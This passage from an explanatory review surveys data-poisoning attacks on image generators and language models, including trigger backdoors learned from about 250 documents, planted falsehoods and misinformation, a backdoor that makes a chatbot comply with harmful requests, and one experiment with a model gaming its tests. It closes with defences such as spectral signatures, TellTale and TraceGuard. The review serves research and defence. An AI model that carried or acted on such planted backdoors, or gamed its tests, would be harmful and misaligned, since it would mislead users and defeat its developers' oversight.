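A correlation among only four concepts could have another cause, but the researchers also ran tests that come closer to showing causation. They added one clean picture of a dog, with its correct caption, to the 20 poisoned samples. The model went back to drawing dogs for "dog" and also drew normal airplanes and trucks again, although the extra picture showed neither. When they instead added ten pictures of cartoon cars, which are much less similar to cats, the dog prompt still scored 80%. Both the damage from a poisoned example and the protection from a clean one therefore extend to prompts that resemble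 the example.

The lack of clean data probably matters as well. The fine-tuning set contains only the 20 memes, so it has no examples to keep the model's trucks looking like trucks. All the test prompts also begin with "a photo of", like the poisoned caption. In Ding and colleagues' preliminary experiment, where poison made up only 1% of the data, poisoning "fish" did not affect the model's images of birds. A similar dilution would probably have confined the memes to prompts for cats and their closest relatives, though the attacker might then have needed more memes.

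### What the stealthier version gains and costs

In the stealthier attack, the attacker chooses an untargeted concept close to the target, such as a dog, and adds a clean example of it to the fine-tuning set.

| Meme | FID, basic attack | FID, stealthier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Most easily learned | 91.9 | 49.4 |
| Second | 46.7 | 42.1 |
| Third | 46.3 | 40.4 |
| Fourth | 44.4 | 42.6 |

For the third meme, the FID is practically the same as the clean model's, but the attack on the target is weaker. For the most easily learned meme, the dog prompt's score fell by 10.9 percentage points and the cat prompt's by 5.4. The dog prompt still scores about 71%, which is surprisingly high for pictures meant to show normal dogs. Either some trace of the meme remained, or ordinary dogs score fairly high against this meme. The attacker also can't list every prompt that might be affected, so some spread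 may remain.

The attacker can reduce the drawbacks by targeting a prompt that already describes roughly what the meme looks like. The model then has less to unlearn, and five samples are enough. For one meme, such a prompt scored 85%, compared with 49% for "dog". Adding a clean picture then brought the FID to within 1.5 points of the clean model's for all four memes. For the most easily learned meme, the added picture lowered the target's score by only 1.7 points. But the attack now reaches only people who ask for something like the meme, and not, say, everyone who asks for a cat.

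Rewording the prompt offers little protection. The planted output appeared just as strongly for "an image of" and "a picture of" as for "a photo of". The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Further fine-tuning on ten pictures of an unrelated subject didn't remove the planted output, and the cat prompt still scored over 75%. The researchers suggest that service owners compare generated pictures with known hateful memes before users see them, and retrain the model with clean pictures for prompts that users report. Both measures work only for memes or prompts that someone has already identified.

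### Adding, replacing and altering modes

The three attacks change the model's distribution in different ways, and the number of poisoned pictures says little about how strong each one is.

| | Poisoned pictures | Share of the fine-tuning data | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nightshade*, on SDXL | About 50 to 100 | About 0.05% to 0.1% | Replaces one mode with another for a prompt |
| Jang and colleagues, Midjourney images | 750 to 3,000 | 25% to 100% | Alters existing modes |
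| *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* | 5 to 50 | 100%, or slightly less in the stealthier version | Adds a mode |

The hateful memes are the clearest case of an added mode. The clean model would not produce a hateful meme when asked for a cat, and its owner would object to one in response to any prompt. For the cat prompt, the attack also replaces a mode, because the cat images disappear as the memes become more common.

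Nightshade does not make the model draw anything it couldn't draw before. If 1% of all requested pictures were of dogs and the poisoned model drew a cat each time, the share of dogs in its output would fall to zero and the share of cats would rise by one percentage point. As in the chandelier example, the model's owner objects only to the mismatch between prompt and picture.

The model still generates backpacks and tarot cards, but some of each now have the logo on them. Because these pictures have nothing in common except the logo, it is more natural to say that each existing mode has changed a little than that the model has gained a new mode with a weight of up to 45%.

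Spread makes the first two kinds of change easier to notice because a tester is more likely to come across them. Suppose a model knows 10,000 concepts and a developer tests 100 of them at random. If the attack affects one concept, the developer has a 1% chance of testing it. If the effect spreads to 50 concepts, the chance of testing at least one rises to about 40%. Spread also shows up in general measures such as FID, which would barely change if the attack affected only one prompt in thousands.

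The logo is an exception because it can appear in answer to almost any prompt and still escape notice. A developer who asks for a dog and gets a hateful meme knows at once that something is wrong, but an unfamiliar logo on a backpack looks suspicious only after the developer has seen it on several other things.

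## What has been shown in language models?

Poisoned training text can make a language model produce a new kind of output. In the best-known experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish, but only after a trigger. Language models also repeat planted falsehoods when answering ordinary questions, but it is less clear how many documents that takes.

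### What counts as a mode in text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any particular long passage is extremely unlikely. A mode of text therefore has to be a kind of continuation. If A is the set of all continuations of that kind, the mode weight in context c is

w(A | c) = Σ m(x | c), summed over every continuation x in A

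where m is the model's distribution and c is a question, an instruction or the start of a document.

If a model picks 400 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 200,000, each possible string has a probability of 1/200,000⁴⁰⁰, but the total probability of gibberish is almost 1. The probability of a kind of output can also depend on context, as it depends on the caption in an image generator. For example, a story-writing model could praise a cigarette brand in a fifth of its stories about badgers and in no others.

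Models learn kinds of output as well as particular strings. In one test from *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on fine-tuned models, ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years. The poisoned models produced an average of 39 different years from the attacker's list of 56, and 82% of the listed years in their output had never appeared in the poisoned examples.

### Where the poison gets in

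Developers first pretrain a model on a vast collection of text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of instructions and good answers. Many also have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model towards the ones they prefer. An attacker can corrupt any of these three kinds of data.

Pretraining data are the easiest to reach because anyone can publish on the web. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia just before the site's regular copies are made. Wikipedia supplies 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an openly documented model, so the attacker would control up to about 0.27% of that data. Attackers can also post comments on websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a planted comment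 has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to try to post comments on about 192,000 pages to get 250 documents in, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting.

Developers check fine-tuning data more carefully, but outside contractors often write it, and an attacker could infiltrate a contractor. In preference data, the attacker can mark a harmful answer as the better of two whenever the question contains a trigger. Earlier researchers planted backdoors by corrupting the reward model this way. The reward model learns from people's comparisons and scores answers during later training.

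Most early attacks targeted fine-tuning, because pretraining cost too much to repeat. *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones*, a 2023 workshop paper, reported successful attacks with poison in as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used a trigger phrase to damage performance on hundreds of tasks outside the poisoned data. Poisoned answers that just repeated the phrase cut accuracy by 39.3 percentage points on average, compared with 20.0 for random answers. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) set a stricter test by requiring each poisoned answer to be fluent and sensible enough to pass a human check. One of its attacks made a model refuse requests it should have answered. Other early attacks poisoned models that write code.

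These papers showed that fine-tuning attacks were possible, but pretraining looked safe because poisoning the same percentage of its data would require far more text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, or weights, one per cent of the pretraining data would be 2.6 billion tokens.

### 250 documents and a trigger

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and academia challenged the habit of measuring poison as a percentage of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The main runs used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or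 500 poisoned documents at random through the data.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The random tokens differed between documents, so a model could not succeed by memorising one string.

Souly and colleagues measured the attack's effect by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

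| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share of poisoned documents fell by a factor of about 22, but the backdoor was no less effective. Whatever their size, the models also learned the backdoor after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents.

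Two opposite effects of model size might have cancelled out. Larger models learn more from each example, which helps the attacker, but they also see more clean text, which might dilute the poison. To separate these effects, the researchers trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data. The attack worked about equally well, but the amount of data varied only fourfold for each model, so a slow dilution could go unnoticed.

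Gibberish is a harmful mode as defined so far, because the owner doesn't want it, but its content isn't harmful. It won't mislead a reader, and only someone who supplies the trigger sees it. It may also be unusually easy to learn, since producing it requires no knowledge.

In an experiment on a more structured behaviour, Souly and colleagues taught Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed its pretraining partway through and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Again, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In one test, it needed four batches made up entirely of poison, or about 4,100 examples. Packing poison into a few batches is inefficient, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, so this number isn't directly comparable with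 250. The study found that the required number stays roughly constant for a given behaviour, but 250 examples may not be enough for every behaviour.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The researchers report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning in small-scale tests. They do not claim to have shown a complete attack on a finished chatbot.

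The fine-tuning experiments did plant harmful content. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot, learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave the same pattern.

### False beliefs on ordinary questions

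An attacker who wants to reach the public needs harmful output to appear without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested one attack of this kind and three triggered attacks in pretraining. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. As is standard, they fine-tuned each model on good answers and then trained it on preference data.

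In the trigger-free attack, called belief manipulation, the poisoned documents were invented conversations about 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons. The answers always favoured the attacker's choice, for instance by saying that one brand of printer is better than another or that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. After all the later training, the models were still biased towards the planted answers on questions worded differently from those in the poison. One 7-billion-parameter model replied that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave made-up areas for both.

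This is better evidence of a harmful mode than gibberish after a trigger, because anyone who asks is exposed to the falsehood. Its main weakness is that the researchers measured whether the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative, not how often the model would generate it. The attack also used a lot of poison. At 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, or at least a million for each comparison if it was spread evenly.

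One of the triggered attacks, which made the model repeat its private instructions, survived the later training. A second, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive, although the trigger still often led to broken text. The third made the model produce gibberish and survived even with the poison cut to 0.001%.

The same figure, 0.001%, appears in a study of medical misinformation that Alber, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes how they simulated an attack by implanting false medical information in a popular training dataset. NYU Langone, where the research took place, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. According to Futurism's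 *Poison the AI Well*, the corrupted models still performed just as well despite their errors, so an owner who relied on standard tests could miss the problem.

This study is closer to harmful mode poisoning than any of the gibberish experiments, because the planted content is harmful in the ordinary sense and needs no trigger. The poisoning raised the model's risk of error, but that doesn't mean the model usually gives the false answer. The study also measures the poison as a share of the training data, so it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough.

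### From a false answer to a false decision

A model can learn a falsehood thoroughly and still not act on it much. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements per country. Matched control models received true statements in the same places. When asked directly, the poisoned models favoured the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

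The researchers then used the models' answers in a guessing game that never appeared in training. A board showed eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. Following a fixed rule, the researchers asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was among four of the cities, and picked the city that best fit the answers. The table shows three of the eight models.

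| Model | False capital, asked directly | False capital in the game, after true statements | False capital in the game, after false statements | Correct in the game, true → false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |

The game's codes correct any single wrong answer, which partly protects the player but explains only part of the gap. On one question that separated the true capital from the false one, the poisoned Qwen model gave the answer that fit the false capital 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models. The poisoning also caused errors other than the planted one. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 percentage points, but its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. A mixture of true and false answers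 can make the rule select a third city.

Tian and Rizoiu repeated the experiment with real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom faced charges over deliberately lit fires. The researchers put 100 passages based on such posts into a training run, where they made up 1.76% of the tokens, and gave the models 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings. None of the requests contained the claim, and ten didn't mention arson.

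The models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after corrected posts. The claim was most common in public briefings, appearing in seven of nine. The models often failed to reproduce the number 183 but still repeated the story of the arrests. In a further test, models trained on the misleading wording made the claim even when the training text gave the correct count of 24. The samples are small, and results varied considerably across the three training runs (5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers). Still, they show models producing a planted kind of text in response to requests that a journalist or official might make.

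Some fine-tuning data cause harm without containing any harmful text. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and Venkatesh (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned models on false but innocuous answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more strongly a model disbelieved the answers, the more its behaviour deteriorated on unrelated subjects. This differs from image generators, for which poison apparently has to contain the unwanted content in some form. Screening a language model's training data only for harmful text could therefore miss data that lead the model to produce it.

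### Does the count or the share matter?

Researchers have usually reported the amount of poison as a share of the training data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, for example, recorded it as a percentage for each attack. Souly and colleagues argue for reporting the number of poisoned samples instead. The evidence supports them for backdoors, but the relevant share may still matter a great deal for trigger-free attacks.

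The Bayes' rule calculation for image captions suggests why. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so an ideal model would always answer it with the planted output, however large the training set. But clean documents do affect how the model answers a question about a drug. If an attacker adds 250 false documents about the drug to a training set with 750 true ones, the model would give the false answer 25% of the time. If the training set were ten times as large, with 7,500 true documents, the same 250 false ones would reduce that to about 3%.

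Real models don't learn a backdoor from one document, and even 100 were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The number required seems to reflect how much practice a model needs to learn the association. Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Their gibberish attack clearly worked with about a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000, and the threshold in Souly and colleagues' study lay between about 170,000 and 420,000. Zhang and colleagues' experiment alone can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from that of their share of the training data, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

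In their fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues added one harmful request with no trigger and a refusal for every harmful request with a trigger and a compliant answer. The poison therefore remained half of all harmful requests even as the ordinary instructions grew a hundredfold. The experiment shows that ordinary instructions barely dilute the poison's effect, but it is weaker evidence about what a hundredfold increase in refusals would do.

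When true and false statements compete directly, the reported shares of poisoned data are much higher. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining models on paired true and false claims, and poisoning ratios of 50% to 100% changed more than 55% of answers from true to false. The finding of medical harm at 0.001% may still be consistent with this, because that figure is a share of the whole training set rather than of the text on one topic. If a medical topic made up 0.01% of a training set, adding misinformation equal to 0.001% of the set would make about one token in eleven on that topic false. A decisive test would hold the number of false documents fixed and vary the number of true ones on the same subject, across several model sizes, but none of these studies did that in pretraining.

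Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the model gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

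In training sets fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and disappeared when all or none of them were. A similar pattern appeared with harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests under an instruction that invited it to. Mixing in clean examples under a normal instruction raised the rate of broadly misaligned answers under the instruction that invited gaming from 6.7% to 15.7%.

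Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Every poisoned example involves both the number task and the name, so either could predict the German. If the task has weight a and the name has weight b, the poisoned examples require only that a + b = 1. If training penalises a² one-ninth as heavily as b², the penalty is smallest at a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. German is then tied mostly to the number task, and the name has little effect in an ordinary conversation. Clean lists have the task without the name or the German, so they force a towards 0 and b towards 1.

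The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In another experiment, fine-tuning on obsolete bird names made a model write like someone from the 19th century when the trigger was present. The effect appeared in 77.3% of answers from Gemma-3-4b after training on 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, but in 7.7% when a training set of the same size contained 100 poisoned examples.

Some poisoned examples also have more effect than others. In *PoisonForge*, naming the planted item five times in each example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate. To estimate the risk, a developer would need to know how many poisoned examples there are, how strongly each one teaches the behaviour, and how much clean text deals with the same context.

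### A theory based on shares

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how much poison damages a model's handling of ordinary text. For a poisoning rate ε, their measure is

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model on clean text)/(perplexity of a matched clean model) − 1

In training runs with models similar to OLMo, Δ roughly followed a power law, Cεᵃ, where a was not a whole number. Both C and a changed with model size and training length.

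A fractional exponent is surprising. Training leaves the clean model at a minimum of the loss, and a small amount of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε. Because the slope is zero at the minimum, the loss should rise in proportion to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that this is the typical result whenever the loss is smooth enough to have a power series around a well-defined minimum, so a fractional exponent must involve something less smooth.

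They find one candidate in a simplified model that they can solve exactly. It is a linear regression with P weights and D examples, and rests on these assumptions:

- each example carries information about only one weight, chosen at random;
- the size U of a clean example has a heavy tail, with P(U > t) = t^(−q), so rare, very large examples hold much of the information;
- poisoned examples also fall on random weights, but with shifted labels;
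- training limits the influence of any example to a level τ, chosen to keep the total error as low as possible.

A high limit preserves the rare clean examples but gives poisoned examples more influence. The best limit depends on how much data there is for each weight. If P/D stays fixed while ε becomes small, most weights have only a few clean examples, and one poisoned example can move a weight far from its correct value. The error is then k₁τ^(−q) + k₂ετ², where k₁ and k₂ are constants. The two terms balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(q+2)), which gives an error proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

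If clean data become plentiful first, each weight gets many clean examples and the poison only shifts an average. The error is then (k₃τ^(−(q−1)) + k₄ετ)². It is smallest when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/q), and at that τ it is proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

| Tail parameter q | Exponent with few examples per weight, q/(q + 2) | Exponent with plentiful data, 2 − 2/q |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
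| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.50 |

Simulations of the simplified model matched both predictions. The link to language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues suggest that stopping training after a finite time acts like the limit τ, because training progresses much more slowly along some directions in weight space than others. This reproduces a fractional exponent only under assumptions about those directions, which they tested on just one small model.

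The theory is consistent with the 250-document study on the attack's stealth. At poisoned shares as low as 0.00016%, it predicts little damage to ordinary text for any of these exponents, and Souly and colleagues found that their models still wrote coherently without the trigger. The theory and the study differ on the effect of adding clean data. With the number of poisoned documents fixed at 250, going from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens should cut the damage to ordinary text by a factor of nearly 5 if the exponent is 0.5, or about 22 if it is 1, but the triggered gibberish in the study did not weaken.

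Δ doesn't measure what the model does after a trigger, so the theory can't confirm or refute the claim about a constant count. Halder and colleagues also used higher poisoning rates than the backdoor studies, and warn that the law they observed may not extend to arbitrarily small rates.

Their simplified model does hint at how a constant count could arise, although they don't use it this way. Give the trigger a weight of its own that no clean example touches, and let n poisoned examples push it towards a value y. Their formula then sets the weight at

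φny/(ρ + φn)

where φ is P/D and ρ is a penalty on large weights. In the main runs of Souly and colleagues, parameters and data grew in proportion, which corresponds to a fixed φ, so only the count n would matter. If the data grew and the model didn't, φ would fall and the backdoor would weaken. Training a small model on far more than twice the usual amount of text, with the number of poisoned documents held at 250, would test this.

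## Can the poisoned examples be found in the training data?

A developer can find many openly harmful examples by checking the training data one item at a time. Examples that look acceptable individually are harder to find, because the attack is visible only when the developer compares many of them. Two recent methods that compare examples found at least 90% of the poisoned ones in all their main tests. But none of the models attacked was an image generator, and one of the methods failed against some attackers who knew how it worked.

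### Checking examples singly or together

Suppose the children's publisher runs a content filter over its 100,000 pictures. The filter flags 95% of cigarette advertisements and wrongly flags 1% of clean drawings. It removes 950 of the 1,000 advertisements and 990 of the 99,000 drawings, and the poisoning rate falls from 1% to about 0.05%. The publisher loses few clean drawings, but it has to know what to look for, because a filter for nudity and violence would let the advertisements through.

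This kind of filter doesn't help against the Silent Branding Attack, because the attack's small logo looks suspicious only when it recurs across many pictures. Pan and colleagues observed trigger amplification, so the developer might even notice a repeated mark in the model's output before noticing it in the training data.

Poisoned examples are even harder to find in associative poisoning, because the attacker uses only genuine photographs and changes how often two features occur together. A developer who knew the correct frequencies could restore them by removing suitable photographs, even if the attacker had not supplied them.

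### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Two methods from 2018, both designed to find backdoors in classifiers, look for groups in a trained model's internal representation of its data. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) describes how they work and tests them on generative models.

The spectral signatures method has five steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
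2. Record the model's internal representation of each example, which is a long list of numbers.
3. Subtract the average list from each one.
4. Find the direction v along which the lists vary most.
5. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along v, and remove the examples with the highest scores.

If R(x) is the representation of example x and R̄ is the average, the score is

((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

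The method assumes that poison causes the largest variation in the data. A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. If the average poisoned example lies at distance d from the average clean one, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between them. Suppose the examples otherwise hardly vary along that line, but the clean ones have a standard deviation of s along some other line. Then v points towards the poison only if

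d > s/√(ε(1 − ε))

At a poisoning rate of 20%, d has to exceed 2.5s. At 1% it has to exceed 10s, and at 0.1% about 32s.

With a classifier, the developer can examine each label separately, which concentrates any poison that shares a label. With a prompted generator, the developer could similarly group the pictures by caption. When 1,000 of the 4,000 pictures captioned as badgers are advertisements, the required distance falls to 2.3s. A generator without prompts has no captions to group by. The developer also has to decide how many examples to remove, and *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this requires knowing the poisoning rate.

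Activation clustering relies on the idea that a backdoored classifier can reach the same label in two ways. It might label one drawing "otter" because of the animal's shape and another because of a yellow star in the corner. For each label, the developer records the activity of the classifier's last hidden layer on each example and compresses it to a few dimensions. A clustering algorithm such as k-means then divides the examples into two groups, placing each with the nearer of two centres and moving the centres until the groups stop changing. The developer then checks how well the two groups separate.

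The method assumes that the two ways of reaching a label produce clearly different activity, which is doubtful even for backdoors. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* reports that backdoored models tend to map clean and poisoned examples of the target class to similar areas, even when the examples differ greatly. K-means produces two groups even when there is no poison, and might separate swimming otters from sitting ones.

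### A test on code generators

Improta tested both methods on CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, three models that she fine-tuned to turn a description of a programming task into Python code. The poisoned examples had no trigger and paired ordinary descriptions with code that did the task insecurely. The training set had about 1,200 examples, of which 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% were poisoned.

She also tried Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known unsafe patterns. Semgrep judges each example separately and doesn't need a trained model.

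The table gives F1 scores, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned and recall R is the share of poisoned examples that the method flags. The last column shows the score a developer would get by flagging every example.

| Poisoning rate | Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ | Spectral signatures, AST-T5 | Spectral signatures, CodeBERT | Semgrep | Flagging everything |
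|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 15% | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

The best F1 score for spectral signatures is hardly better than the score for flagging everything. The method had some success that the F1 score doesn't reflect, since half of the examples it flagged in that run were poisoned, compared with a fifth of the whole dataset. But it flagged only about a tenth of the data and found only a quarter of the poisoned examples.

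Activation clustering was no more reliable. Improta tried four versions, and none was consistently the best. At 20% poison, the highest F1 was 0.40 for AST-T5 and 0.34 for CodeT5+, while scores for CodeBERT were often near zero. On clean data, one version wrongly flagged 1% of the examples and another flagged 61%.

Semgrep did best because insecure code is harmful in itself, so a tool can detect it without comparing examples. Even so, at a rate of 5% it found only 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones.

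These poisoning rates are far higher than those in the pretraining attacks. The lowest, 5%, is 50 times the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used, and about 30,000 times the share of tokens that Souly and colleagues poisoned in their largest model. Semgrep wrongly flagged 91 of 1,200 clean examples. If it had the same false-positive rate on a million examples, 0.1% of them poisoned, and found 60% of the poison, it would flag 600 poisoned examples and about 76,000 clean ones. A developer with plenty of code might accept losing the clean examples, but 400 poisoned ones would remain in the data.

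The failures are harder to interpret because the study used small models and a small dataset, and CodeBERT wrote poor code to begin with. Improta reports the general quality of the generated code but not how often it was insecure, so some of the undetected poison may have had little effect.

### Following each example through training

Gao and colleagues developed TellTale, which examines how the model's loss on each example changes during training. They presented it at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2025. They reason that a model learns a backdoor as a separate task, so its loss on poisoned examples changes differently from its loss on clean ones.

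The developer trains a model normally and records every example's loss after each pass over the data. TellTale discards the part of the record before the model's overall loss levels off, because clean and poisoned examples differ more clearly after that. A small neural network compresses what is left, and a Fourier transform expresses the result as a combination of waves, each with a strength and a timing. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then searches for dense groups of examples. Unlike k-means, DBSCAN doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance, so it can leave a clean dataset as one group.

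The Fourier transform makes detection much more accurate. In one test on CIFAR-10, the full method found 99.9% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. Without the transform, it found 83.3% and wrongly flagged 40.1%.

| Test | Poisoning rate | Poison found | Clean data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four kinds of trigger | 1% or 5% | 97.2–99.9% | 0.14–0.23% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label attack | 0.05% | 96.0% | 0.61% |
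| CIFAR-10, trigger that works on one class only | 1% | 97.4% | 0.31% |
| ImageNet, trigger that works on one class only | 1% | 98.7% | 0.75% |
| Spoken digits | 1% | 94.7% | 0.27% |
| Film reviews | 3% | 99.4% | 0.17% |
| Estimating age from faces | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |
| CIFAR-10, no poison | 0% | – | 1.24% |

Gao and colleagues claim in their abstract at least 95.52% detection and at most 0.61% of clean data flagged in all evaluations, but three of these rows fall outside those limits. The results are still very good. In the clean-label test, TellTale found 24 of the 25 poisoned images among 50,000 and wrongly flagged about 300 clean ones, so a low poisoning rate doesn't always prevent detection.

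The victim models were all classifiers except the age estimator, so none was generative, and all the attacks used triggers. Generative models also have losses, so a developer could try TellTale on them, but it might work less well. TellTale needs many passes over the same data, whereas a language model may be trained on most of its pretraining documents only once. In diffusion training, each example gets a different amount of random noise every time, so its loss varies for reasons unrelated to poison. A developer could reduce this problem by measuring the loss at fixed noise levels.

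### Looking for agreement between rankings

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) presents a filter for paired images and text that doesn't require training the victim model. The filter uses CLIP to compare each pair with others in the collection.

One of its measures is neighbour support. For picture i with caption yᵢ, TraceGuard finds the ten most similar pictures and averages the similarity between their captions and yᵢ:

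S(i) = (1/10) Σⱼ sim(yᵢ, yⱼ)

It then does the reverse, starting from the ten most similar captions and comparing their pictures. If a cigarette advertisement is captioned as a badger, the pictures most like it are probably other advertisements with the same caption, so its support in the first direction is high. But most pictures with similar captions are genuine drawings of badgers, which look nothing like the advertisement, so its support in the second direction is low.

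The two directions count as separate features. Four more features measure whether starting from pictures or captions leads to different neighbours, how much similarity drops between the two, how often a phrase recurs, and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit better with the captions of similar pictures.

TraceGuard combines the six features into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each example in the top 10%. It uses these counts to choose an initial group of suspected examples. It may then replace that group with examples that share an uncommon phrase, or with a small group whose feature values differ greatly from the rest. The amount of data removed therefore varies between datasets, and the developer doesn't need to know the poisoning rate.

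Li and colleagues tested a filter called TraceGuard against 19 attacks. On average, it removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The best of three other filters found 46.9% of the poison and removed 23.0% of the clean data. When models were trained on the filtered data, the measure of attack success was at most 1% in 13 cases.

Nine of the attacks targeted generative models that write text about images. Across these nine, TraceGuard removed an average of 97.9% of the poison and 6.3% of the clean data. One of them, Shadowcast, is a trigger-free attack that makes a model describe one concept as another. TraceGuard removed all of Shadowcast's poison and 7.4% of the clean data, and the attack's success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%. The model's score on its normal task also fell, from 90.2% to 72.0%. Removing only the poison gave a similar score, so the loss of clean examples doesn't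 explain the fall.

Finding most of the poisoned examples is not always enough to stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of those used in ToxicTextCLIP, an attack on a model that matches images with text, but the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate comparison, removing all the poisoned examples cut the success rate to 1.6%, so the few TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack.

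### Attackers who know the filter

Li and colleagues also tested TraceGuard against attackers who had full knowledge of it. These attackers varied the wording of the poisoned text, altered the pictures to fit better with their neighbours, or did both. The table shows averages over three training runs. MP-Nav targets a model that generates text, while the other two attacks target models that match or retrieve images and text.

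| Attack and change | Success without filter | Poison found | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 87.4% | 100% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings | 87.3% | 100% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++, four wordings and altered pictures | 8.1% | 1.0% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav, original | 94.3% | 100% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav, altered pictures | 3.9% | 75.0% | 0.8% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 26.5% | 100% | 1.6% |
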